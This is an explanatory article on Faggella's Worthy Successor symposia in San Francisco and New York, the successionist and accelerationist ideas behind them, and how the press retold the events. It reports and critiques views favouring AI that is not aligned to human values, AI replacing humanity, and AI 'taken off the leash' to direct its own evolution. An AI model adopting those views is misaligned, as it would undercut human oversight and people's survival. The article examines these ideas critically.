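# The 2025 Worthy Successor Symposium in San Francisco and Its Press Coverage

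## The symposium, its organiser and the idea it was named after

About 100 people attended the Worthy Successor symposium in San Francisco in June 2025 to hear talks on what kind of intelligence should come after humanity. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs an artificial intelligence (AI) research firm, organised it at a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. The magazine Wired reported on the event, and other outlets summarised its report. One of these summaries, Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025), describes the gathering's premise that advanced AI may one day be so superior to people, morally as well as intellectually, that it should guide the future of life. The writer Ginevra Davis, the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson and Faggella spoke on consciousness, ethics and the values such an AI ought to pursue.

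The exact day is uncertain. Today's General Counsel called the symposium recent on 16 June. Victor Tangermann wrote that it took place "over the weekend" in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, an article for the technology site Futurism.

Explaining to Wired why he had brought people together, Faggella said the big laboratories know that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, is likely to end humanity, but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it". Tangermann repeats the remark but quotes no evidence that the laboratories believe this. The complaint about silence is too strong as it stands, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has publicly warned of inequality and mass surveillance as results of AGI, and Elon Musk has argued that unregulated AI could be the "biggest risk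 we face as a civilization". But both men were describing AI as a danger to guard against, not discussing which sort of machine ought to inherit the world, a subject that a company with customers and investors would understandably rather avoid.

The guests are harder to identify. In a LinkedIn post that Tangermann quotes, Faggella wrote that they included founders of AI companies valued at between $100 million and $5 billion, along with "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". Faggella was describing his own event, and nobody could check his claim about philosophers without a list of names. Today's General Counsel adds that people from major AI laboratories attended, but does not name the laboratories or give the number of people. Neither outlet names any guest who did not speak. The valuations also reveal little about the founders' work, since some AI founders train advanced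 models and far more sell products that run on someone else's.

### Faggella's two occupations

Faggella founded and runs Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, which mostly studies where AI adds value or changes routines inside large banks, drug companies and retailers. The technology journalist John Koetsier says in *After AGI with Dan Faggella* that he has interviewed nearly 1,000 AI leaders, many of them executives at very large companies.

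Koetsier asked Faggella where the business people he knows stand on the posthuman future. Most of them, Faggella said, will not discuss it. Some regard it as science fiction. Others, he thinks, cannot bear the idea and prefer to believe that in 20 years their children will still be enjoying the family lake house. He conceded that he seldom spends an interview on the question, since he is usually there to ask a bank how it uses AI. His explanation is rather convenient, because it treats disagreement as avoidance. But his observation that the business people he knows best do not share his preoccupation is more credible, because it goes against his own interest. It is also a reason for caution in interpreting the San Francisco guest list.

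Those who do want to talk about it appear on The Trajectory, an interview series that Faggella launched in March 2024. The first guest, Yoshua Bengio, who is among the most cited computer scientists alive, discussed why the world should not rush into AGI. The second, the investor Jaan Tallinn, argued for a pause. The Worthy Successor episodes began on 26 July 2024 with The Trajectory's *Nick Bostrom* (2024), an interview with the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Faggella's notes to *Nick Bostrom* list the questions that the whole show pursues: who holds power over AGI and what their incentives are, what posthuman future people are heading for or should head for, and what to do about it.

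*The Trajectory* released its thirty-fourth Worthy Successor episode, with the philosopher David Pearce, on 25 September 2026. The guests in the series do not share a single view. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued that goodness, suffering and moral progress may be ideas that do not apply outside the present human setting, which would leave little basis for judging a successor worthy. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, another guest on *The Trajectory*, called AI a "deep fake of intelligence". Appearing on the show plainly does not imply endorsement of Faggella's views, and there is no obvious reason to treat attending his symposium as an endorsement either.

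### What would make a successor worthy

Faggella uses "worthy successor" to mean a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer it to steer the future in their place. TechTarget, a technology publisher that interviewed him for its podcast, quotes his written definition, under which a worthy successor would surpass humanity as a whole in intelligence, capability, the power to survive "and (subsequently) moral value".

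Faggella appears to have reached this position by 2023. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on how people might lose control of AI, cites a 2023 text of his as an example of a nuanced case for human succession, one that opposes human torment and destruction. The citation is weaker evidence of when he began using the phrase "worthy successor". The phrase is in the title of his essay *A Worthy Successor – The Purpose of AGI*, to which his episode notes for *The Trajectory* repeatedly refer listeners, and it was certainly in use by July 2024, when he gave the name to the interviews.

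Much of the argument depends on the bracketed word in the definition, which, read plainly, makes moral value follow from capability. A critic can grant that a machine might outdo people at everything and still deny that this would make it matter more. Faggella defended the step to Koetsier by comparing humans with the amino acids from which life came. He argued that humans experience far more richness than those amino acids did, so there is presumably as much richness again beyond humans, and it would be a pity if intelligence stopped here. This assumes that whatever comes next will have experiences at all, and that a trend running from amino acids to people will continue in machines. Faggella says that his friend Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has worked on AI risk for many years, rejects the conclusion because he thinks posthuman value, however great, does not count if it is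 not human.

Faggella's forecast is separate from his ideal. He told TechTarget that once AGI exists, humanity will most likely "fade out" before very long, that people will probably not have much control over the process, and that they might at least try for "a nice way of bowing out". Many people who fear AI would accept something like this forecast, but they see it as the reason to stop building AI. Faggella thinks instead that some versions of this outcome would be good, and that choosing among them is the most important task people now have.

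In the Koetsier interview, Faggella sorted opinion on a grid of destinations and routes. The destinations are preservation, which means building nothing that goes beyond humanity; progression, which means enhanced people with powerful AI as their tool; and ascension, which means letting intelligence rise past people as it once rose past fish. The routes are tight national and international control, collaboration through treaties and international bodies, and complete openness without regulation. Faggella put himself at ascension by way of collaboration, but added that it may make sense to stay at progression for a while. He does not believe that running the first promising system on the most computing power will automatically produce a worthy successor, and he wants enough coordination to avoid an arms race. He placed Bengio at progression, also by collaboration, and described him as open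 to a gradual ascension eventually.

This fits his remark to Wired, reported by Tangermann, that the San Francisco group was "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress, if anything". The remark was convenient for a host speaking to a reporter, but he had expressed much the same view to Koetsier.

### The vocabulary of succession

AGI has no agreed definition, even among the companies trying to build it. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a test of economic output and leaves open whether the system has any inner life. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. People who argue about successors usually mean superintelligence, even when they say AGI, because a machine merely equal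 to people would have no special claim to replace them.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims or values its makers intend. Most AI companies say they want it. The view now known as AI successionism instead holds that AI should replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans die out. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), successionists also believe it is wrong to align AI with human values at all, since AIs could become our moral superiors. Someone could think that machines might come to deserve moral consideration, or even to matter more than people do, without thinking that humans have a duty to hand over the world to them.

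The philosopher Émile Torres dislikes the label for another reason. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that it covers only people who want newly built, independent machines to displace humanity. According to Torres, many more technologists want posthumans to replace the biological species but expect to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. That hope belongs to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. Torres uses the term "pro-extinctionism" for any view on which posthumans should replace the human species, which includes both camps.

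The argument has a weakness, which Torres acknowledges and tries to address. Someone could want posthumans to exist and also want ordinary humans to go on living beside them. Torres replies that this coexistence would not last, because the old species would be useless to the new one and would use up resources. That reply is a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and someone who disputes it does not necessarily favour human extinction.

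The distinction between merging with machines and being replaced by them matters to the symposium because Faggella's own material does not clearly separate the two. The standard description of *The Trajectory* begins with the claim that "AGI and man-machine merger" will expand the process of life beyond humanity. The same invitation could have suited a guest who hoped for an enhanced brain and one who was content to see the species end.

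### From the Page quarrel to effective accelerationism

Faggella did not start this argument. People usually trace its origin in Silicon Valley to a 2015 falling-out between Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Musk repeated the story under oath on 28 April 2026, his first day of testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. In *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Eva Roytburg (2026) reports Musk's testimony that Page had predicted an AI utopia, that Musk had worried Page was not taking the risks seriously, and that Page had then called him a "specieist". The word, more often spelled "speciesist", describes someone who favours a species merely because it is their own. Philosophers had long used it about the treatment of animals, and by Musk's account Page extended it to digital minds.

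Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports Musk's testimony that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

Musk was recalling a conversation with a former friend eleven years later, and the story supported his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. He told the jury that the insult was the reason OpenAI exists. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told", and repetition has made it sound more certain. Vox states as fact that Page thought digital minds should take over, without saying where the account comes from. Musk's own position has since become harder to interpret. In an October 2026 post on X, reproduced in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), he wrote that spreading superintelligence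 to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one, and many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people.

The quarrel was private when it happened. The idea gained a public following through effective accelerationism (e/acc), which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022 under the online name Based Beff Jezos. Verdon describes it as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. The movement advocates developing advanced AI as fast as possible, and Verdon has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* dates an earlier attempt at an actual religion of AI, Way of the Future, to 2015, but e/acc reached people with money. According to Vox, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen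 named its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who heads the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computing company.

Vox also counts Altman among the supporters, based on a post in which he told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". This is weak evidence, because the post reads as a boast about speed, and a person can want to build AI quickly for money, for medicine or to beat a competitor without wanting humanity to be replaced.

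Faggella and the accelerationists agree that intelligence should go beyond the human form, but they disagree about whether the process can be trusted. Verdon's followers have faith that the universe tends towards intelligence and that the results will be good if people speed the process up. Faggella thinks the first powerful system might be a worthless successor, which would be, by his own standards, the worst possible outcome. The symposium's focus on worthiness reflects that fear.

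The organiser knew his views were uncommon. At a later symposium in New York, he told a speaker who wanted AI to remain a tool that the speaker was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. The San Francisco audience had also come to an event whose title stated its thesis. It is therefore unclear, despite the size of the mansion and the valuations of the guests' companies, whether the gathering showed what AI insiders believe or what one organiser's guests came to hear.

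## What the three speakers argued

Today's General Counsel summarizes each of the three talks in a sentence or two, drawn from Wired's report, and Tangermann covers them more briefly. These summaries show what each speaker concluded, but seldom why. Johnson and Faggella have explained their views at greater length elsewhere, though they may not have repeated those explanations in San Francisco. Much less material is available on Davis's views.

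### Davis and cosmic alignment

Davis argued that hard-coding human values into AI may be futile. She proposed "cosmic alignment" instead, meaning that designers should build AI to pursue values beyond those humans now understand. Today's General Counsel spells her first name "Ginevera", but she is probably the Ginevra Davis whose five essays in the magazine Palladium appeared between January 2022 and June 2023. Those essays deal with child-rearing, a mathematician's genius, social life at Stanford and the subculture around digital collectibles, and none is about AI alignment.

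Neither outlet reports her reasons, and "futile" could mean more than one thing. She may have meant that nobody can write down human values completely enough for a machine to follow them. That may well be true, but it is a poor argument for cosmic alignment, since people who cannot specify the values they already hold would find it even harder to specify ones they have never thought of. The argument also doesn't fit current practice, since developers mostly train language models on human judgments and written principles, which does not require a complete list of values.

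A better argument starts from the moral mistakes of the past. Many societies have thought slavery acceptable, and a powerful machine with its makers' values fixed in 1700 might have defended it indefinitely. People today have little reason to think they are the first generation to avoid a comparable mistake. If they are making one, an AI that could notice it would be preferable to one that could only preserve it.

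It is hard to tell a discovered value from an error. Suppose a very capable AI concluded that some arrangement of matter with no people in it was supremely good. If its makers could follow the reasoning and came to agree, the value was within reach of human judgment, and "cosmic" adds little to the older idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they thought more clearly. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a related point in an essay, which says that on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is the same as what we would want if we were ideally reflective. But if the makers could not follow the reasoning, they would have no obvious way to distinguish the AI's conclusion from the product of faulty training.

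Other fields have ways round this problem. A computer can check a proof line by line even if no person understands the whole of it, and people can judge a chess program's baffling moves by whether it wins. Ethics has no agreed way to check an answer and no final result to judge it by. Developers could look for agreement among separately trained AIs, but those systems learn from mostly the same human writing and could share its mistakes. An AI could also build a record of persuading people on smaller moral questions. This would justify some trust, though perhaps not on questions that people cannot judge at all.

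Forethought's essay offers two further replies to the worry that AIs pursuing the good would end up somewhere alien. One is that the future is likely to be far from ideal anyway, so handing it to AIs only has to turn out better than not doing so. The other is that human values will change greatly over long periods whatever people do. Neither reply fully answers the worry. Judging one future better than another already requires a standard of value, and people may reasonably care whether their descendants changed their own minds or a machine changed the world for them. The essay's suggested compromise is more attractive. Current values would govern the surrounding region of space, while AIs would use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. A mistake about the good would then do people much less harm, provided that the AIs kept to the agreement.

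### Johnson's argument from consciousness

Johnson warned that creating AI without understanding consciousness is risky, and said that people may be building entities they cannot control or trust. Tangermann also reports the view that people should teach machines to pursue "the good" or risk enslaving something that can suffer. He attributes this view to speakers at the event without naming them, but it fits Johnson best, since Johnson wrote about suffering in AI systems as early as 2015.

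Ignorance about consciousness could lead to two opposite mistakes. People could treat conscious machines as mere tools, and copy, work and delete them by the million. They could also mistake an unfeeling machine for a conscious one and trust it with the future for that reason. The second mistake is worse for anyone who hopes for a successor, because a machine civilisation might then last for billions of years without any conscious being to enjoy it.

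No accepted test would rule out either mistake. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025) argues that it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AIs are conscious. It describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with almost no instructions, and every conversation turned to consciousness. The result is striking but weak evidence of feeling, because a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing might produce such talk without experiencing anything.

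Johnson has another reason to distrust what machines say about themselves. In *A Paradigm for AI Consciousness* (2024), he argues that atoms are a firmer basis for a theory of consciousness than bits, partly because which program an object is running can depend on who is interpreting it. He has used the example of a shaken bag of popcorn. Under some contrived interpretation, the moving kernels carry out the computation of a mind in agony, and under others they do not, so a purely computational theory seems to leave no fact about whether anyone suffered. Defenders of computational theories reply that a system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received, which popcorn would not.

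Johnson also claims that brains and computers have very different physical shapes. He locates these shapes in "branchial space", Stephen Wolfram's term for a map of how the possible branches of a physical system's history relate to each other, and proposes electromagnetism as a practical stand-in for them. If he is right, a computer might reproduce everything a person says while having a different experience, or none. This part of the theory is highly speculative, but the general warning does not depend on it, because anyone unsure which physical systems are conscious faces the same two mistakes.

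A theory of consciousness would help people decide whether controlling an AI wrongs it. It is less clear why the theory would help them control the AI, since engineers can test whether a system follows instructions without knowing whether it feels anything.

Johnson has an unusually definite idea of what "the good" might be. *Michael Johnson*, The Trajectory's notes to his interview with Faggella, connects him with the symmetry theory of valence. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. The theory holds that a mathematical object could represent each experience exactly, and that the more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the experience.

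This could give a machine something to pursue only if experiences had exact mathematical descriptions, valence were the same property in every conscious being, and somebody could measure it in machines as well as brains. Those are scientific claims that research could in principle support or refute. But pleasantness would also have to be what makes a life or a world good, and there would have to be a correct way of adding it up across different beings. Measuring symmetry could not establish either of these claims. A person who values truth, freedom, or keeping promises could accept the whole theory of valence and still reject the goal.

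The science of valence is also unsettled. In *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, the researcher Cameron Berg argues that valence is prediction error relative to a goal, which signals whether a learner is getting closer to that goal or further from it. On Berg's account, the evaluative process central to learning is identical with conscious experience, so a computer that learns in this way would feel something, whatever its physical shape. Berg and Johnson could therefore disagree about whether the same AI was suffering during training. Berg's account would also make positive feeling a poor guide to the good, because a machine with terrible goals would feel better as it approached them.

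Johnson once proposed a more modest use for a theory of valence. If an AI were considering a large intervention, its makers could estimate how much of the pattern corresponding to pleasure would remain afterwards. A steep fall would suggest that the plan was probably bad. They could also look for profound suffering in early AI systems and halt any that showed it. These checks assume only that happiness matters a lot, and far more people would accept that than the claim that nothing else matters.

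### Faggella's duty to build

Faggella closed the symposium by calling on the audience to embrace "axiological cosmism", his view that intelligence exists to discover and extend value in the universe, not only to serve people. He wants a successor to have consciousness and autopoiesis. Biologists coined the second term for the way a living cell continually produces its own parts. Faggella uses it for a system's capacity to create and renew itself and to develop new powers and new forms of value.

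According to Tangermann, he invoked Baruch Spinoza and Friedrich Nietzsche in support. Spinoza thought that each thing strives to persist and identified its essence with its power to act, while Nietzsche described man as a bridge and not a goal. It is fairly easy to see what Faggella takes from each of them. His talk and his other statements suggest an argument along these lines:

1. Humans have found only a small part of the value that could exist.
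2. The purpose of intelligence is to discover and extend that value.
3. A mind far more capable than ours could reach forms of value that we cannot.
4. It would need consciousness to experience that value, and autopoiesis to go on finding more.
5. People can affect whether the minds that follow them have these traits.
6. Greater value creates a duty to bring it about, even if the beings who enjoy it are not human and take our place.
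7. People therefore have a duty to build a worthy successor and let it steer the future.

The conclusion depends on the claim about duty. Someone could agree that human experience is a tiny part of what is possible, and that a machine might explore the rest, without feeling any obligation to build it. Speaking on Faggella's programme, Joe Carlsmith, who works on AI alignment and the philosophy of value, took a similar position. According to The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, he thinks the successor should be a wiser civilisation with AI to help it. People could then look for undiscovered value themselves.

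Some familiar moral theories support part of Faggella's argument. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that classical utilitarians base moral standing on the capacity for pleasure and pain. On that view, if a machine could feel far more joy than any person, its interests might carry far more weight than ours. But giving a being's interests more weight once it exists is different from having a duty to create it or to step aside for it. Classical utilitarians also wouldn't value autopoiesis for its own sake, since a machine that stayed the same and was perfectly happy would be just as good.

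Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, start from similar traits but reach a very different conclusion. They argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational, and that people should prevent human extinction. They consider a successor only if something like climate change or an incurable virus has brought humanity to the brink of extinction, and its task would be to preserve human value and pass it on. Faggella would have people build one even if humanity were in no such danger. He and Lavazza and Vilaça disagree about whether greater value elsewhere can ever outweigh the value of humanity.

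In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, the commentator David Shapiro (2026) responds to the duty Faggella proposes by asking, "says who?" Shapiro used to believe that humans were a stepping stone to machine life, and he still expects machines to surpass people in practically every capability that matters. But he denies that this superiority would entitle them to take over the cosmos. This is a good objection, and Shapiro makes it while accepting most of the forecast. He goes too far, though, when he claims that Faggella must regard humanity as unworthy and irredeemable. Faggella's argument requires only that something better is possible, and he can believe that without despising humanity, just as parents can hope their children will surpass them without despising themselves.

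A deeper objection is that value is always value to someone. Medicine is good for patients, and music is good for listeners. If nobody who would benefit from the undiscovered value exists yet, it is hard to see who loses anything when people decline to create it. An essay on the wiki of Ljudmila, a Slovenian arts and technology association, touches on the same difficulty in discussing whether one can judge a world without people from the point of view of the universe. The essay leaves open whether such a view from nowhere is coherent, and calls the question perhaps intractable.

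Faggella's best reply is that he already requires the successor to be conscious. Its discoveries would be good for it, so nobody has to believe that value can exist without a mind. He could add that people are glad evolution did not stop at fish, even though no fish would have missed what came later. The first point counters the charge that his future would be empty. The second is less convincing because people are among the later arrivals, and their gladness does not show that the fish would have had a duty to make way if they had been able to choose.

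### Where the speakers disagree

According to the outlets, Davis did not require the AI to be conscious. An unfeeling machine could carry out cosmic alignment, but Faggella would regard the result as a failure. Johnson would want to know what the machine was before asking it to pursue anything.

Johnson and Faggella may also disagree about how much there is to discover about value. According to The Trajectory, Johnson believes that human experience occupies one small corner of a vast space of possible minds, which is close to Faggella's starting point. But if symmetry is what makes any experience good, people may already know in outline what value is, and the remaining work is to find or build more of it. Faggella expects a successor to find new kinds of value.

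Neither outlet reports that Davis or Johnson called for humanity to disappear. An AI that seeks better values might conclude that it should look after people, and Johnson's concern about enslaving machines is compatible with never building them.

### A successor, but later

Faggella urged people to design successors, but in the same talk he warned that the race to AGI was moving recklessly and without enough moral reflection. He told Wired that the point of slowing down was "to make sure we're going in the right direction". These positions are compatible, because someone can want a successor to exist and still think now is a bad time to build one.

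Let p be the chance that a successor built now would be worthy, q the chance if people wait, and r the risk that another catastrophe ends civilisation in the meantime. If an unworthy successor would have no value, and a few decades hardly matter to a mind that might last for billions of years, waiting is better whenever q(1 − r) is greater than p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 10% and r is 5%. If waiting raised the chance of a worthy successor to 20%, the chance of a good outcome would be 19% after allowing for catastrophe, and waiting would be better. If it raised the chance only to 10.5%, the result would be just under 10%, and Faggella ought to prefer building now. His case for delay therefore depends on people learning something useful while they wait. An accelerationist who trusts the universe to produce good results sees nothing to gain by waiting.

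This is hard to reconcile with his forecast that people will have little control over how humanity fades out, because delay achieves little if they have almost none. His position makes sense only if even a little influence is worth having, which it could be if the result could be a posthuman intelligence that would, as he told TechTarget, "go populate galaxies". He does appear to take governance seriously. Alongside the Worthy Successor interviews, The Trajectory runs a series on AGI governance, including an episode with Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, on the need for new global coordination.

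It is harder to say what would end the delay. To recognise a worthy successor, people would need to detect consciousness in a machine and tell new value from error, and they cannot yet do either. Until someone solves both problems, which could take a long time, Faggella could remain allied with people who never want a successor.

All of this is evidence about the views of only three people, one of whom invited the other two to speak. Today's General Counsel describes neither invited speaker as a builder of AI. Neither outlet quotes any of the guests from the laboratories on what they thought of the talks.

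## How the press reported the event and its New York sequel

Wired published the only known eyewitness report of the San Francisco symposium. Tangermann, Today's General Counsel and El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, all retell Wired's story, so their agreement on a point does not make it more certain. They are also second-hand sources for what Wired reported, so a detail that all three omit may still have been in the original.

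Some of the details attributed to Wired are things a reporter could observe, such as the mansion, the size of the crowd and the gist of the talks. The rest is what Faggella told the magazine, and it is evidence only of what he believes.

### How the San Francisco story changed

Tangermann and Today's General Counsel wrote within days of the event. El Cronista's article is undated but says the gathering took place "some months ago". Its account differs the most of the three.

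| | Tangermann | Today's General Counsel | El Cronista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests | "Top minds in AI" | About 100 people from major AI laboratories and "intellectual circles" | More than 100 philosophers, businesspeople and scientists with great experience in AI |
| Purpose | To imagine humanity handing over power | To explore what comes after humanity | To debate how the world might end |
| Outcome | None | None | The experts settled on humanity's successor |
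| Faggella's caution | A call to slow AI down | A warning about a reckless race | A duty to design the successor properly |

Each retelling made the guests sound more distinguished. Tangermann's headline promises "Top AI Researchers", but he identifies no AI researcher among those present. The headline was more flattering than Faggella's own boast on LinkedIn of founders and philosophers. Tangermann also calls Faggella a "generative AI entrepreneur", which suggests someone who builds the technology, although his firm mostly studies how other businesses use it. A hurried reader of Today's General Counsel could think that most of the 100 guests worked at laboratories. El Cronista says everyone there had great experience in AI, but that would include Davis, whose known essays are about other subjects. It also reports that the full guest list was never made public, and the important names it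 gives are those of the three speakers.

The reported purpose of the event also changed. Tangermann describes it as a "mind-bending exercise" of the imagination. El Cronista announces in a subheading that the experts have already decided what will happen when the end of the world comes, and says below it that the meeting defined humanity's successor. In the next paragraph, it reports only that someone suggested the heir could be an AI. None of the three outlets mentions a vote or a joint statement, and it is hard to see what authority guests at an evening of talks would have had to decide anything.

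El Cronista also described the AI as taking over after humanity had died out, so nobody would have to give anything up. That is closer to the emergency Lavazza and Vilaça imagine than to Faggella's proposal, in which people would choose a successor while humanity still existed. The retelling made the meeting sound more powerful and its central idea less disturbing.

Faggella's remark that the big laboratories know AGI is likely to end humanity also took on a different meaning in the press. He made it to Wired to explain why he had organised the event. El Cronista lists it among "disturbing revelations" heard at the event about what the industry's leaders really think, and infers a worrying gap between what executives know privately and what they tell the public. Its only evidence is this remark by Faggella, who does not run a laboratory, so an outsider's opinion reads like an admission by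 the companies.

His call to slow AI down got less coverage as the rest of the story got more. Tangermann includes it, but only at the end of the article, where many readers would never reach it. Today's General Counsel omits it but keeps his complaint that the race to AGI is reckless, from which a careful reader might guess that he wanted a slower one. El Cronista omits both. It calls his proposal thoughtful and likens it to appeals by Bill Gates and Elon Musk for stricter regulation, so its readers would learn that he favoured care, but not that he wanted to slow AI down.

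Summaries have to leave things out, and a call for slower progress complicates a simple story about people welcoming their replacements, so leaving it out need not have been an attempt to hide it. But the omission matters because it makes it easy to mistake the host for an accelerationist, when he fears that companies will build the wrong successor in a hurry.

Tangermann objected to the whole discussion on different grounds. He called AGI a "distant dream of tech that isn't even close to existing" and pointed to a paper in which Apple researchers found that the reasoning of leading models collapsed on sufficiently complex problems. AI had advanced much further than this suggested by late 2026, when AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His article was also rather inconsistent even in June 2025, because its headline presented the guests as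 the top minds in AI while he treated their belief that AGI was coming as a fantasy. If the headline was right about the guests, their belief deserved more weight than he gave it.

Today's General Counsel told lawyers to prepare for new rules on intellectual property, liability for autonomous systems and long-term existential risk. Liability has some connection to Johnson's fear of machines that nobody can control, but nothing in the article's account of the talks concerns intellectual property. The article also complained that climate change and threats to democracy "remain unacknowledged", but did not make clear whether this complaint came from Wired or was its own.

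### The New York symposium

Faggella held his second gathering at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox, which published her article on 28 May 2026. It is the only known eyewitness report of the New York event, and it describes the audience much better than the retellings of Wired's story do.

The symposium was by invitation only, and the organisers let Samuel in on the condition that she quote nobody by name except the keynote speakers. She says they set this condition because the guests know their view is taboo. That is plausible, although private policy meetings often have similar rules so that employees can talk without seeming to speak for their employers. Faggella defended the event's thesis on stage under his own name, but the rule concealed who agreed with him.

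According to Samuel, attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. She offers their presence as evidence that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. She names the companies, while the outlets that retold Wired's story referred only to major laboratories. But she does not say in that passage how many people came from each company or what work they did. They could have included both engineers who hoped for a successor and safety researchers who wanted to hear the other side.

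One speaker, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress and Under Secretary of the Army, openly opposed the premise, telling the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. "You're a brave man for entering this room!" Faggella replied, before adding his remark about the only room in the country where most people would disagree. Samuel could name only keynote speakers, so Carson was presumably one, and Faggella must have known roughly what he would say. Faggella has also interviewed him for The Trajectory, in a series on US-China relations. The exchange is fairly good evidence that Faggella tolerated dissent and thought most of the room agreed with him, though this was his own estimate of an audience he had assembled.

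In his talk, Faggella ridiculed the idea of preserving the human species as it is. People could tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes", he said, or they could ask "the cosmic questions". (Human cells normally have 23 pairs.) He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. The flame, he said, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He suggested that if AI could carry it much further than people can, into kinds of bliss and moral value nobody has dreamed of, people should perhaps let it. Samuel reports that the audience applauded loudly.

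The comparison overlooks that one torch can light another and go on burning. Conscious machines could spread through the galaxy while people carried on living on Earth, and anyone who cared only about spreading the flame would have no reason to object. Faggella needs a further claim to get from the spread of consciousness to the replacement of humanity, such as Torres's prediction that posthumans and ordinary humans would not coexist for long. The comparison also holds only if the machines would feel anything at all.

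Applause is weak evidence of how many people accepted the argument, because audiences also applaud talks they disagree with. Samuel learned more afterwards, when Faggella and about two dozen guests went for drinks on a nearby hotel balcony.

### On the balcony

The guests on the balcony held different positions, and not all of them called themselves AI successionists. Samuel divides them into transhumanists, who hope to keep some version of humanity going, and posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. This division is hard to reconcile with the start of her article, which introduces the attendees as a group as part of the successionist subculture. Carson plainly does not belong in it, and some of the transhumanists may not have thought they did.

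A biologist sitting across from Samuel wanted people to merge with AI. He proposed to have AI work out the best way to do this, and then to "take it off the leash" so that it would control both its own evolution and ours. Only a select group of people would make it through the transformation. Samuel drily observes that these would presumably be the sort of people who get invited to drink cocktails at AI symposia in Manhattan.

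Merging with a machine may offer people little protection under the biologist's plan. They can hope to keep what they value about themselves only if they have some say over the result, and he would give up that say once AI had designed the procedure. He also expected most people to be left out, and for them the merger might be hard to distinguish from replacement.

The man beside Samuel, a researcher at one of the major AI companies, went further and told her it would be all right if humans did not survive at all. He said cheerfully that he was "okay with it" "on the cosmic level," because AI systems have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

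This is the most important remark in what the public has seen of the two eyewitness accounts, because a person who helps an AI company do its research accepted human extinction in front of a reporter. His reason is weak. A library also preserves human writing, and hardly anyone would find the death of every reader more acceptable because the books survived. If he answered that an AI, unlike a library, can use what it has learned to write and discover new things, his argument would depend on that new activity, and he would still need to explain why it matters if nobody experiences it.

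Faggella wants a conscious successor, so he should find the researcher's reason inadequate too, because it would apply just as well to an unfeeling machine trained on human text. The most extreme opinion Samuel heard on the balcony therefore did not really reflect Faggella's philosophy, even though the researcher was a guest at his event.

It is also unclear how much the researcher meant by it. Someone can be "okay" with a distant outcome on the cosmic level and still be horrified by the thought of it happening to his children. Accepting an outcome is different from wanting it or working towards it, but headlines tend to lose that distinction. Landymore's Futurism article about a Wall Street Journal essay begins by describing some industry figures as "pretty okay" with humanity being replaced or wiped out, but its headline is *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

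### How the New York story changed

Retellings of Samuel's article contain more obvious errors than retellings of Wired's. The Ukrainian news site 112.ua, in *Could AI Succeed Humanity?*, dates the New York symposium to September 2023, two years too early. That would place it before the San Francisco event and before Faggella had launched The Trajectory.

112.ua also misreported the exchange with Carson, presenting the only named opponent at the symposium as a supporter. It lists him as a notable participant a few lines after stating that attendees argued for AI as humanity's successor even if humans went extinct. It quotes his wish for AI to be a tool as an expression of the event's goals. Faggella's joke about Carson's bravery makes no sense in this version, and 112.ua explains it as praise for the attendees' boldness in tackling difficult topics.

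Automated summaries made other errors. PulseAugur's *Technologists to Discuss Human Extinction as Desirable Outcome at 2025 Symposium* describes the event as upcoming and credits Faggella with a "perspective on preserving humanity", though he had told the audience that preserving humanity as it is would be silly. A summary on the site Feedbagel, which lists Samuel's article as *Inside the movement of AI successionists*, calls the movement "fringe but growing". Samuel had written that it was not fringe, so the summary misreports her article, though its description may be more accurate than hers.

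Samuel also discussed successionism with Sean Illing on Vox's podcast The Gray Area. The interview brought her reporting to a larger audience but did not add a second eyewitness account.

### What two witnesses can establish

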